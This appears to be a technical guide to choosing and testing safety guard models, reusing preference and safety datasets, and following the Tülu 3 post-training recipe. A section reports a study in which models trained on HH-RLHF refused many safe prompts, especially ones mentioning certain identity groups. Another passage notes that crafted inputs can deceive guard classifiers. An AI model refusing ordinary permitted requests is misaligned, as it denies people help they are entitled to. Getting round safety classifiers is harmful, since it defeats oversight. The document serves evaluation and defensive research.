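A guard model may need different settings for prompts and answers. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard on a range of public datasets. On prompts, the model's F1 score was 83.7% in loose mode and 76.5% in strict mode. On answers, strict mode scored higher, at 81.3% against 79.1% for loose mode.

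Deployers should measure delay separately, on the hardware the product will use. Artificial Analysis sent each model 20 warm-up requests, discarded those results, and then timed 450 more requests, one at a time. A deployer should repeat this test with as many simultaneous requests as the product gets at its busiest, and look at the slowest responses as well as the average.

Much of the difference in speed between guard models comes from written reasoning. Liu and colleagues tested guards on eight inputs at a time. Llama Guard 4 took 62 milliseconds per input, and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard took 64. GuardReasoner, which is the same size as that Qwen3Guard, writes about 270 tokens of reasoning before its verdict and took 792 milliseconds. Its average F1 across prompts, answers and refusals was 84.0%, slightly below Qwen3Guard's 84.5% in loose mode. Liu and colleagues' own guard, which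 reasons in internal states instead of text, averaged 84.9% and took 57 milliseconds per input.

A deployer that runs the assistant on its own machines can also avoid a separate guard model. *PGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, describes a small classifier that reads the assistant's internal activations while the assistant generates text. On an assistant with 122 billion parameters, the classifier added 0.8% to 2.3% to total response time.

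The deployer should repeat the test whenever the policy, the guard or the assistant changes, and label a fresh sample every few months in case users' behaviour has changed. Wu and colleagues found that people can deceive even strong guards with crafted input, so good results on ordinary traffic don't show that a guard is secure.

### Why two comparisons disagree

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, tested 14 guards on 79,331 samples. It ranked them by recall, the share of harmful samples they caught, on the grounds that missing harm is worse than a false alarm. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard came first with 84.0%. Llama Guard 4 caught 33.3%, and the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard came second from last with 24.9%.

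*Shieldstral* reports a much higher score for gpt-oss-safeguard. In Mistral's comparison on 13 text datasets, the same 20-billion-parameter model averaged an F1 of 84.9%, level with Mistral's own guard at the top, compared with 38.0% in Harsh and colleagues' test.

Different measures explain little of this, since both tests report F1. The test material matters much more. Harsh and colleagues combined four public datasets, and the guards' recall varied widely between them:

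| Source | Samples | Share labelled unsafe | Qwen3Guard 4B recall | Llama Guard 4 recall | gpt-oss-safeguard 20B recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts | 67,521 | 46.8% | 80.1% | 22.0% | 20.2% |
| BeaverTails | 11,553 | 100% | 94.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% |
| StrongREJECT | 154 | 100% | 54.6% | 92.9% | 83.1% |
| HarmBench | 103 | 100% | 100% | 92.2% | 80.6% |
| All | 79,331 | 54.7% | 84.0% | 33.3% | 24.9% |

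RealToxicityPrompts supplies 85% of the samples, so it largely determines the overall score. It contains passages of ordinary web text, each split into a prompt and a continuation. An automated tool scored both parts for qualities such as insult, threat and profanity. For each of seven qualities, Harsh and colleagues averaged the two parts' scores, and they labelled a sample unsafe if any average was above 0.5. They gave the guards only the prompts, so some labels may reflect words in the continuation that were not part of the guard's input.

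StrongREJECT and HarmBench consist of requests for dangerous help, which is closer to what a chatbot's guard has to catch. Llama Guard 4 caught over 90% of them and gpt-oss-safeguard over 80%. Weighting all four datasets equally would raise Llama Guard 4's recall from 33% to 68% and gpt-oss-safeguard's from 25% to 55%. Qwen3Guard would still have the highest recall, at 82%, even though it missed nearly half of the StrongREJECT requests.

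A different problem with BeaverTails is that Harsh and colleagues evaluated only prompts, while Mistral uses the dataset to test how guards judge answers. A guard given only a harmless question should pass it, even if the answer is harmful.

Much of Llama Guard 4's low score arises because its taxonomy doesn't match the labels. It has no category for profanity, and it caught 12% of the profanity samples, compared with 81% of those about violence. Harsh and colleagues suggest that it relies on matching keywords. A simpler explanation is that Meta never trained it to treat swearing as a violation.

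That explanation works less well for gpt-oss-safeguard, because Harsh and colleagues gave it policies written for their own categories. But they don't publish those policies or say which one they used with each text. The model caught only 37% of the violent samples, which might reflect its own weakness or badly written policies. They also don't report how much reasoning the model did, whereas Mistral set the model's reasoning effort to high.

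Other results are closer to Mistral's. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives the 20-billion-parameter model an F1 of 79.9% on ToxicChat and 82.9% on a moderation dataset OpenAI released in 2022. OpenAI applied its own internal policies to its own dataset, which probably raised the second score. Mistral also has a commercial interest in its comparison, but it had no reason to overstate a competitor's performance. For a chatbot with a carefully written policy, 84.9% is the better guide to how gpt-oss-safeguard will perform, while Harsh and colleagues' result is more relevant to a site that wants to remove abusive language.

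Qwen3Guard's first place depends on Harsh and colleagues' decision to count its third label, "controversial", as unsafe. Counting it as safe raises precision from 68.8% to 89.1% but cuts recall from 84.0% to 46.8%, which would put the guard tenth. Mistral averaged the results from both ways of counting.

Ranking by recall alone also favors guards that flag too much. A program that flagged every text would have 100% recall and rank first. Its F1 would be 71%, higher than that of 8 of the 14 guards, because more than half of the samples are labeled "unsafe".

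Even the direction of a guard's errors can change from one test to another. In Harsh and colleagues' test, the smallest ShieldGemma model had the highest precision of all 14 guards but missed 55% of the unsafe samples. In Wu and colleagues' test, the ShieldGemma models wrongly flagged large amounts of safe content.

### When harm is rare

Harsh and colleagues don't report false-positive rates, but these can be calculated from their precision and recall figures. Qwen3Guard caught 84.0% of the 43,393 unsafe samples, or about 36,400. Since 68.8% of the samples it flagged were unsafe, it must have flagged about 53,000 in total, including about 16,500 of the 35,938 safe samples. Its false-positive rate was therefore about 46%.

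In a real product, harmful messages might make up 1% of traffic. If r is recall, f the false-positive rate and b the share of traffic that is harmful (the base rate), then:

`precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))`

If 100 of 10,000 messages are harmful, Qwen3Guard would catch 84 of them and wrongly flag about 4,550 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so about 2% of its flags would be correct. The table gives the same calculation for other guards.

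| Guard | Recall | Implied false-positive rate | Harmful messages caught per 10,000 | False alarms per 10,000 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B, "controversial" counted as unsafe | 84.0% | 46.0% | 84 | 4,554 | 1.8% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B, "controversial" counted as safe | 46.8% | 6.9% | 47 | 682 | 6.4% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 33.3% | 11.0% | 33 | 1,090 | 3.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 24.9% | 7.2% | 25 | 712 | 3.4% |

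These rates come from the paper's main results table. The paper's chart of right and wrong verdicts implies higher rates for several guards, including about 21% for gpt-oss-safeguard. The table is the safer source because its precision, recall and accuracy figures are consistent.

When the "controversial" label is counted as safe, Qwen3Guard has a false-positive rate close to gpt-oss-safeguard's but catches nearly twice as many of the samples labelled unsafe. So strictness alone doesn't explain its lead on this material.

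Ordinary traffic should produce far fewer false alarms than these samples. All the safe samples come from RealToxicityPrompts, and about 79% of them have a toxicity score between 0.3 and 0.5, just below the cut-off for "unsafe". A reasonable person might flag many of these, probably. Harsh and colleagues also report results with the cut-off at 0.3, which leaves only the 7,479 mildest samples as safe. Those results imply that Qwen3Guard flagged about 25% of them, roughly half its rate on the full set. Even these samples are web text, whereas people often ask a chatbot for help with homework, emails or code.

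*PGuard* reports results on more typical requests, using harmless queries from Alpaca (a set of instructions for training assistants) and WildChat (a collection of real chatbot conversations). Versions of Alibaba's guard flagged between 3.7% and 5.1% of these queries on average, and both types of Qwen3Guard flagged more in strict mode.

Even a 5% false-positive rate is high when harm is rare. If 1% of inputs are harmful, a guard with that rate and 84% recall would raise 495 false alarms for every 84 correct flags, so about one flag in seven would be right. For half the flags to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.85%.

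How the software handles a flag therefore matters as much as the choice of guard. If it blocked every flagged message, a 5% false-alarm rate would mean refusing one harmless request in twenty. It could instead send flagged messages, about 6% of the traffic, to a slower, more thorough model, as OpenAI does with Safety Reasoner. If the second model confirmed nine in ten of the correct flags and cleared nine in ten of the false alarms, about 76 correct flags and 50 false alarms would remain. The real gain would probably be smaller, because two guards often make the same mistakes.

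### Other languages and specialist subjects

Most public tests are in English, and guards with similar English scores can perform very differently in other languages. *Shieldstral* reports results by language on two multilingual datasets. On English prompts, Mistral's guard scored an F1 of 91.4% and gpt-oss-safeguard 87.7%. On Indonesian prompts, Mistral's guard fell to 55.5% and gpt-oss-safeguard to 78.5%. WildGuard matched Mistral's guard in English but scored only 33.5% in Arabic. The gaps were much smaller for answers, so a guard may be usable for checking answers but not prompts.

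The language of the policy can matter too. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) started from questions written by experts in six African countries, including health workers, lawyers and religious leaders. Language models turned these questions into policies of five to eight rules, and into conversations that obeyed or broke them. The researchers then translated the policies and conversations into ten African languages.

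| Guard | F1, all in English | F1, African-language conversation with English policy | F1, both in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3% | 84.9% | 78.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1% | 81.5% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 63.7% | 30.3% | 41.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.2% | 44.5% | 37.6% |

Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3 apply their own taxonomies, so they were at a disadvantage even in English. For gpt-oss-safeguard, the results favour keeping the policy in English, especially with the larger model. But the translations came from Google Translate, and speakers checked samples of 20 each for only four of the languages. Although the researchers used an automated score to discard poor translations, errors in the remaining policies may account for part of the drop.

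A specialised guard was not always the best choice here. Meta's general-purpose, 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 scored 98.5%, 87.6% and 76.5% with the policy in its prompt. A deployer who already runs such a model can include it among the candidates with little extra effort.

A guard model can also miss harmful requests that use specialist vocabulary. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "List methods to obscure high haircuts in asset evaluations". In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so the request is for help misleading people about that risk. The paper introduces a test of 2,275 items from finance, medicine and law.

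WildGuard scored an F1 of 84.4% on the prompts, Llama Guard 3 scored 71.1%, and the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma scored 17.3%. OpenAI's moderation service scored 0.5%. ShieldGemma's low score again partly reflects its policy, because financial deception isn't among its four advertised categories. Choi and colleagues' own guard scored 93.3%, but they used much the same method to produce its training data and the test. When they trained it without the specialist examples, it scored 85.3%, close to WildGuard. A bank with its own examples might therefore gain more from fine-tuning an existing guard than from switching to another.

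The labels in this test deserve some caution, because three language models assigned them and people with relevant experience checked only the finance portion. Some labels are debatable. For example, one prompt labeled harmful asks how to make a risk-free profit by betting on the same event with several bookmakers, which Choi and colleagues themselves note isn't always illegal.

Results are even less consistent for dangerous science. In *PGuard*, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard scored an F1 of 95.1% on the biology prompts in the SOSBench dataset and 8.5% on those in WMDP. WMDP consists of exam-style multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Whether a guard should flag them depends on the product. The developers of a university biology tutor and those of a public chatbot could reasonably choose differently.

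### Policies with many rules

Policy-adaptive guards do well on short, simple policies. In Mistral's test of custom categories, which checks one question at a time, gpt-oss-safeguard scored an F1 of 94.1% and Mistral's guard 91.3%. But small changes in scope could affect performance. In *Shieldstral*, gpt-oss-safeguard scored 96.0% on the broad category of hate and harassment but 65.0% on attacks on groups, a narrower category within it.

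Real policies are often longer, and their rules affect one another. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) pairs 1,000 conversations with policies at three levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, a policy has about 16 independent rules. At the middle level, it has about 29 rules, including exceptions that can cancel a rule and conditions that can make one stricter. The hardest level states similar rules using invented concepts that the policy defines, so that a model can't rely on safety concepts learned in training. An answer counts as exactly right only if the model names every broken rule and no others.

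| Model and method | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions added | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B, whole policy at once | 36.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B, one rule at a time | 37.5% | 28.4% | 5.2% |

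This measure is demanding because a typical conversation breaks about six rules and a single error makes the whole answer wrong. Many products only need to know whether a message breaks any rule. The test also provides little information about false alarms on conversations that break no rules, so a deployer still has to measure those.

Even so, the drop from 38.6% to 2.0% is a strong reason not to give gpt-oss-safeguard a long policy full of exceptions all at once. Checking one rule at a time restored most of the lost accuracy, but Zhang and colleagues had already grouped each rule with the parts of the policy that affect it. A deployer would have to do the same and run about 29 checks per conversation instead of one.

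The errors also suggest what to include in a test sample. With independent rules, models often reacted to a keyword without checking who had made a statement or whether the speaker was rejecting it. When rules had exceptions, they often applied an exception because a single phrase seemed to fit, and overlooked context that ruled it out. The sample should include quotations, denials and near misses for each exception, as well as clear violations.

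## Building and reusing open preference and safety data

Guard models and assistants both learn from labelled examples, which a team can download instead of labelling its own. Some datasets, such as HH-RLHF, contain preference pairs. Others contain single prompts or answers with a safety label, such as "unsafe" or "fraud". Anyone reusing either kind needs to know how the labels were produced.

### From two answers to a reward

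To make a preference pair, developers sample two answers to one prompt, from the same model or from different ones, and have a person or another model choose between them. They then fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a number, r. The usual method assumes that the chance of answer A beating answer B depends only on the gap between their numbers:

`P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))`

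Suppose a user asks how to get a tight ring off a swollen finger. Answer A suggests soap and cold water, answer B suggests pulling harder, and a worker picks A. Partway through training, the reward model scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.5. The gap is 1, so the formula gives A a 73% chance of being picked. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the worker's choice, here 0.31. Training changes the model's parameters to reduce that loss. If the scores move to 1.7 and 0.3, the probability rises to 80% and the loss falls to 0.22.

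If the worker clicks on B by mistake, the loss is 1.31 and training pushes the two scores in the wrong direction. The push is proportional to the probability that the model gave to the rejected answer. That probability is 0.73 after the mistake and would have been 0.27 after the right click, so a wrong label on an easy pair like this one pushes nearly three times as hard as a correct one. Correct labels on similar pairs can outweigh a few random mistakes, but not a bias that most of the labellers share.

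Adding 100 to both scores would leave the probability unchanged, so a score has no meaning by itself. If both answers are bad, training still raises the score of the less bad one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the assistant on the same comparisons without a separate reward model, and it has the same weakness.

### What the main datasets contain

Each line of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset holds one "chosen" and one "rejected" text. According to Anthropic, the helpfulness pairs come in three batches. The first uses answers from its basic 52-billion-parameter models, the second uses answers picked by an early reward model, mostly as the best of 16, and the third uses answers from models that Anthropic kept updating during collection. The harmlessness pairs come only from the basic models. In the published files, "chosen" already marks the less harmful answer, so reversing those labels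 would make them wrong.

*BeaverTails* (2023), from researchers at Peking University, introduced a dataset that compares answers on both helpfulness and harmlessness, whereas each pair in HH-RLHF is judged on only one of the two. Workers first checked each question and answer against 14 harm categories and labelled the combination safe or unsafe. They then ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A developer can train a reward model on each ranking and decide how much weight to give each. PKU-SafeRLHF, a later dataset from the same project, also keeps the two judgements separate. It adds three levels of severity and comparisons that weigh helpfulness against harmlessness in a single choice.

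UltraFeedback collected answers from 17 language models and used GPT-4 to score them for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Developers then pair the answers and treat the higher-scoring one as preferred.

Other datasets suit guard models or safety training better than reward models. Ai2 trained WildGuard on WildGuardMix, which it described at release as the largest open safety dataset of its kind. Ai2 also published WildJailbreak, which grew out of its work on jailbreak tactics, and CoCoNot, which covers requests that an assistant should not simply fulfil, such as those that are dangerous, rest on a false premise or ask for something the assistant can't do. NVIDIA designed Aegis 2.0, also called Nemotron Content Safety Dataset V2, to suit commercial use (*Aegis2.0*, 2025).

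| Dataset | What the labels record | Size |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | The more helpful or less harmful of two answers | About 160,000 pairs, 42,000 of them on harmlessness |
| BeaverTails | Safe or unsafe, 14 harm categories, and separate rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness | 99,734 distinct question–answer pairs and 361,903 comparisons |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Safe or unsafe, 19 harm categories, severity, and separate or combined preferences | 265,000 question–answer pairs and 166,800 comparisons |
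| UltraFeedback | GPT-4's scores for four qualities | Answers to more than 60,000 prompts |
| WildGuardMix | Harmful request, refusal, harmful answer | 92,000 examples |
| Aegis 2.0 | 12 main harm categories and 9 finer ones | 33,416 interactions |

### Whose judgement the labels express

Although HH-RLHF is a large dataset, Bai and colleagues report that roughly 20 crowdworkers produced about 80% of their data. They assessed these workers mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, which was easy to judge, rather than on whether they agreed about which answers were helpful or harmful.

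Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, examined what the workers had chosen. They took a random tenth of the 42,000 answers that workers had preferred as less harmful, and sorted them by hand:

- In 11.8%, the assistant refused or explained why the request was harmful.
- In 44.5%, the assistant failed to answer, for instance by writing nonsense, repeating the question or misunderstanding it.
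- In 43.7%, the answer was itself harmful, and won only because the other one was worse.

Only one person sorted each answer, so the exact shares are uncertain, but a developer who wants examples of good refusals will find few here. The prompts also vary widely in severity. Some workers asked about violent crime, while one asked what the assistant would write with alphabet soup, and nothing in the data marks how severe each prompt is.

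To see what a model learns from this, Chehbouni and colleagues used DPO to train three small, older models that had not had extensive safety training. After training on the helpfulness half alone, GPT-2 refused almost nothing. After training on the whole dataset, it refused 61% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, a test of excessive caution, but also 34% of the safe ones. It refused 92% of safe questions that mentioned African Americans, compared with 20% of those that mentioned older people.

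One likely cause is that words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmlessness half, while "old" and "young" appear more often in the helpfulness half. When the researchers removed every pair whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms, GPT-2's refusals of safe prompts fell to 23%. But its refusals of unsafe prompts also fell, to 49%, and another model became slightly more likely to refuse safe prompts, so the imbalance explains only part of the problem. The refusal measure is crude, because it counts phrases such as "I'm sorry" as refusals, and the models had learned to apologise for not understanding. A large modern assistant trained on many other sources would probably show weaker effects.

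An average of 3.34 people labelled each item in the larger version of BeaverTails, which gives a rough idea of how much workers disagree. They agreed 82% of the time on whether an answer was safe, but only 62% of the time on which of two answers was more helpful and 61% on which was less harmful. Two people choosing between the answers at random would agree half the time. Many of these pairs are probably close calls, and the reward formula can represent that. If 60% of workers prefer A, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is about 0.4. But when each pair has only one label, as in the smaller version of BeaverTails, a close call looks the same as a clear preference.

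### How much doubtful labels matter

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, compared five open preference datasets. They used DPO to train eight models of roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters on each dataset, keeping each model's training settings the same across datasets. They then tested the trained models on 14 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, instruction following, mathematics and code.

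Besides UltraFeedback, they used TuluDPO, the preference mixture from Ai2's Tülu 3, and ORPO, a smaller mixture of public datasets. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 has human scores for five qualities of each answer. Code-Preference-Pairs pairs working programs with copies into which its maker inserted bugs.

The researchers also scored every answer with a separate reward model. In four of the five datasets, it scored the rejected answer higher than the chosen one in 20% to 30% of pairs. The share was lower in the code dataset, where a bug makes the worse answer easier to spot.

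The reward model makes mistakes too, so this disagreement rate is not an error rate. Its training data included UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, so it isn't fully independent of them. There are also good reasons to expect disagreement. GPT-4 sometimes gave both UltraFeedback answers the same score, which made the choice arbitrary, and people agreed with UltraFeedback's labels only 59% to 68% of the time. Djuhera and colleagues created the HelpSteer2 pairs themselves by averaging each answer's five scores. Two of those scores measure complexity and verbosity, so an answer could win partly for being long.

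A better test is to remove the doubtful pairs and see whether models improve. The table shows average benchmark scores for the two models the researchers tested, before and after they removed every pair whose label disagreed with the reward model's scores.

| Preference data | Size | Llama 3.1 8B, all pairs | Llama 3.1 8B, disputed pairs removed | Qwen 2.5 7B, all pairs | Qwen 2.5 7B, disputed pairs removed |
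|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50.1 | – | 56.6 | – |
| TuluDPO | 272,898 pairs | 54.0 | 54.9 | 59.6 | 60.5 |
| ORPO | 44,218 pairs | 52.1 | 53.0 | 58.5 | 59.1 |
| UltraFeedback | Over 60,000 prompts | 51.4 | 52.9 | 58.4 | 59.0 |
| HelpSteer2 | 10,681 prompts | 50.4 | 51.4 | 57.0 | 58.6 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | Over 55,000 pairs | 50.2 | 50.6 | 58.1 | 58.8 |

All ten averages rose, by between 0.5 and 1.5 points, although the models were trained on less data. The gains are small, but their consistency is good evidence that at least some of the disputed labels were lowering performance.

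The ranking of the datasets is less informative. TuluDPO came first on average for all eight models, but it is several times larger than any of the others and each model trained on all of it, so its lead could come from better pairs or from more pairs. Adding preference data doesn't always help, though. Three of the five datasets left SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, slightly worse than before preference training.

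### A smaller, filtered mixture

Djuhera and colleagues then built a mixture of their own, UltraMix, from all five datasets. They had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rate the quality and difficulty of every prompt and sort it by type of task, and combined these ratings with the reward scores:

1. They kept a pair only if the prompt was good or excellent, the task was not very easy, and the reward model agreed with the label.
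2. Within each dataset, they dropped the quarter of the remaining pairs whose chosen answers had the lowest rewards. For the code dataset they kept only the top fifth, so that code would not dominate.
3. They removed duplicate prompts, which mattered because TuluDPO already contains much of UltraFeedback. This left about 170,000 pairs.
4. They added back 17,000 pairs, mainly on mathematics and code, and then 3,000 on reasoning and finding information, for which they accepted prompts of average quality.

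The resulting dataset has about 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than TuluDPO, so training on it takes proportionately less computation. It raised the average score to 56.0 for Llama and 62.1 for Qwen, and it beat TuluDPO on all eight models by 1.1 to 2.5 points.

No single filter achieved this. When the researchers pooled the five datasets and removed only the disputed pairs, Llama scored 51.7, below the 54.0 it reached with unfiltered TuluDPO. Filtering the pool only by prompt quality gave 53.3. A team that combines every available dataset may therefore do worse than one that uses only the best of them. About 81% of UltraMix comes from TuluDPO, so it is closer to a cleaned version of that dataset than to an even blend of five.

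Some of the gain may come from fitting the data mixture to the benchmarks. The 170,000-pair version scored lower than TuluDPO on coding and instruction following, so the researchers added data to improve those scores and then measured the final version on the same benchmarks. The results on the six additional models make it unlikely that the gain is specific to Llama and Qwen, but the researchers tested those models on the same 14 benchmarks.

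None of the 14 benchmarks measures harmful answers or refusals, so the study gives no evidence that UltraMix makes a model safer. The filter might even remove useful safety examples. If a worker rightly preferred a short refusal but the reward model scored a detailed answer higher, the filter would discard the pair. A team that filters safety data this way should read a sample of what it discards.

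### Merging datasets with different harm categories

Safety datasets are harder to combine than general preference data because their makers categorize harm differently. BeaverTails and Llama Guard 3 each have 14 categories, but the lists differ. The BeaverTails list, which *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) gives in full, includes animal abuse and "non-violent unethical behavior". It also puts drugs, weapons and banned substances in one category, while Llama Guard has a separate category for indiscriminate weapons. Mapping one list onto the other doesn't show which BeaverTails examples are about weapons, so a person or a model has to read them again.

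The easiest way to combine safety datasets is to reduce every label to "safe" or "unsafe". This discards the categories and hides differences in their rules, since one dataset's makers may have allowed content that another's prohibited. A guard model trained on both then gets contradictory examples with nothing to explain the difference. Mistral avoided some of these problems for Shieldstral by turning each label into a yes/no question that keeps the original category.

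Choi and colleagues relabelled everything instead. For the general part of ExpGuard's training data, they drew on HH-RLHF, Aegis 2.0 and logs of real chatbot conversations. Three language models from different companies each wrote out their reasoning about a text, then assigned it to one of 13 harm categories or to "unharmful". Choi and colleagues kept a text only if at least two models chose the same category, so they discarded any text that all three judged harmful but placed in different categories.

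This produces consistent labels, but they replace the judgements of the people who first labelled the data. It also discards the comparisons in HH-RLHF, because each text now has its own label. The rule also removes texts that fit several categories or none. It removed only 4.8% of the specialist examples that Choi and colleagues had generated, but the removed examples are likely to include the borderline cases that are most useful for training a guard.

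### Test questions and licence terms

Public datasets often share material with public tests. UltraFeedback took some of its prompts from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods and is one of the 14 benchmarks that Djuhera and colleagues used. Llama's TruthfulQA score rose from 56.8 with TuluDPO to 63.3 with UltraMix, one of the largest gains in the study. Both mixtures contain UltraFeedback material, so the overlap doesn't clearly favour either. Without TruthfulQA, UltraMix's lead on Llama would shrink from 2.1 points to 1.7.

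The same problem affects guard models. WildGuardMix includes both a training set and a test set, and researchers use BeaverTails both to train guards and to test them. Before training, a team should search its data for the prompts in every test it plans to report. It also has to trace each mixture back to its sources, since the name "TuluDPO" doesn't indicate that the data includes TruthfulQA prompts.

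Licences vary even among similar datasets. AIKosh's *Anthropic HH-RLHF*, an entry on an Indian government data portal, gives the dataset's licence as MIT, which permits commercial use, although Anthropic describes the data as intended for research. The security company Mindgard's *AI Safety Datasets* page lists Aegis 2.0 under CC BY 4.0, which requires only credit, but Stanford AIMS Lab's *PKU-SafeRLHF* page lists that dataset under CC BY-NC 4.0, which rules out commercial use. A company should therefore check the licence of every dataset in a mixture, because whoever assembled the mixture can't lift the original maker's restrictions.

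### Which answer won, but not why

A preference label records which answer someone preferred but not why. In Code-Preference-Pairs, the working program comes with explanatory comments, while the faulty one has no comments pointing out its bugs. In some pairs, the two programs do the same thing and only the comments differ. A model trained on these pairs could fit the labels by learning either to write correct code or to add comments. A similar problem seems to have affected the apologetic models that Chehbouni and colleagues trained on HH-RLHF. Workers had preferred a confused answer to a harmful one, and the models learned to sound confused.

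Separate scores help narrow down why one answer was preferred to another. A developer using BeaverTails can see that an answer won on harmlessness but lost on helpfulness, and HelpSteer2 has separate scores for correctness and verbosity. Averaging the scores to make ordinary preference pairs loses this information, so the original scores are worth keeping even if the first training run doesn't use them.

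Wu and colleagues note that most safety tests also mark a text as safe or unsafe without identifying the words that justify the label. For their test, TRACE, they had three language models label each text and copy out the supporting passage. They kept a passage only if the model's label matched the majority and the words appeared exactly in the text, and people reviewed the cases where no passage qualified. The guard that did best at finding these passages scored between 84% and 88% (F1) on its verdicts, but below 15% on how closely the words it picked out matched the recorded evidence. Its verdicts may still rest on the right words, because different passages can support the same verdict and most guards haven't been trained to quote evidence. A team making its own dataset can reduce this uncertainty by asking labellers to highlight the decisive words or explain their choice in a sentence,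 at least for the pairs on which they disagree.

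## Following an open post-training recipe from start to finish

A team with good datasets still has to decide which to use at each stage, in what proportions and with what settings. Ai2's Tülu 3 recipe documents these decisions in unusual detail. It has four steps: collecting prompts, SFT, DPO, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards the model when a program confirms that its answer is correct.

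### Collecting prompts and removing test questions

Lambert and colleagues began with about 23.3 million candidate prompts. Nearly 22 million came from OpenMathInstruct 2, a collection of mathematics problems, but the team used only 50,000 of those for supervised fine-tuning. The other 1.4 million included real chatbot conversations, questions written by volunteers and paid experts, programming tasks and requests that an assistant should refuse.

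Where public data fell short, the team had GPT-4o write new problems. Language models tend to repeat themselves when asked for thousands of problems, so each request included one of about 250,000 short descriptions of a person, such as a researcher who works on neural networks. GPT-4o also wrote the solutions to the mathematics problems, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the programs.

The team traced each dataset to its sources to check the licences. It left out ShareGPT, a set of conversations that users had posted online without agreeing to their use in training. It also left out HelpSteer2 and part of UltraFeedback because they contain ShareGPT prompts.

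The team next searched the training data for test questions by comparing runs of eight consecutive tokens. It counted a test question as leaked if more than half of its tokens fell within runs that also appeared in a single training prompt. The team treated a dataset as contaminated if it overlapped with more than 2% of the questions in any test. It then dropped the dataset or, if the data was too useful to lose, removed only the matching prompts. Removing matching prompts cut 11.3% of NuminaMath-TIR, a mathematics dataset, and about 1% of WildGuardMix.

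The method catches copied problems with only the numbers changed, but it can miss a completely reworded question. Lambert and colleagues also tried comparing prompts by meaning, but found it hard to tell a reworded question from a different question on the same topic.

### Supervised fine-tuning

The SFT mixture has 939,344 examples, about 36% on mathematics and 12% on safety. The team kept existing answers if a person or a leading model had written them, and had GPT-4o write most of the rest. To choose the proportions, the team first built a separate mixture for each skill to see how high that skill's score could go. It then combined the mixtures and adjusted them until no skill lagged far behind.

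The team measured what each group of data contributed by retraining without it. Without the mathematics data, the 8-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, fell from 76.2 to 64.1. Without the problems based on descriptions of people, its score on IFEval fell from 72.8 to 53.6. IFEval tests instructions that a program can check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs.

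Anyone repeating such experiments should first find out how much scores vary by chance. When the team changed only the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the examples, the average score varied by 0.3 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and by 2.6 points for the 70-billion-parameter one.

### Direct preference optimisation

SFT uses only one answer to each prompt, while DPO uses pairs, so the model also learns which answers to avoid. For each prompt, Lambert and colleagues sampled answers from four models in a pool that included some with 70 billion parameters or more. For some prompts, one answer came from the SFT model. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5 on the same four qualities as in UltraFeedback. The answer with the highest average became the chosen one, and the team picked the rejected one at random from those that scored lower. The mixture for the 8-billion-parameter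 model has 271,409 pairs.

For a chosen answer c and a rejected answer r, the DPO loss is:

`loss = −log sigmoid(β × [log(π(c) / π_ref(c)) − log(π(r) / π_ref(r))])`

- **π(c)** is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole chosen answer, and π(r) is the same for the rejected answer.
- **π_ref** is the probability from a frozen copy of the model, made before DPO began.
- **Each logarithm** measures how much more or less likely an answer has become since then.
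- **β** sets how much a given change counts. With a larger β, a small change is enough to bring the loss down, so the model stays closer to the frozen copy.

In the earlier example of the tight ring, suppose the frozen copy gives the chosen and rejected answers log-probabilities of −40 and −42. At the start, the model in training matches the copy, so both logarithms in the formula are zero and the loss is 0.69. Later, the model gives the answers −38 and −47. The chosen answer has gained 2 and the rejected one has lost 5, so the difference between the two changes is 7. With β at 0.1, the loss falls to −log sigmoid(0.7), or about 0.40.

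This is the reward-model loss from the previous section, with β times the change in an answer's log-probability in place of the reward. Again, the loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected answers. If the chosen answer's log-probability fell by 1 and the rejected answer's fell by 10, the loss would be lower still, at 0.34, even though the model would have become less likely to give the chosen answer.

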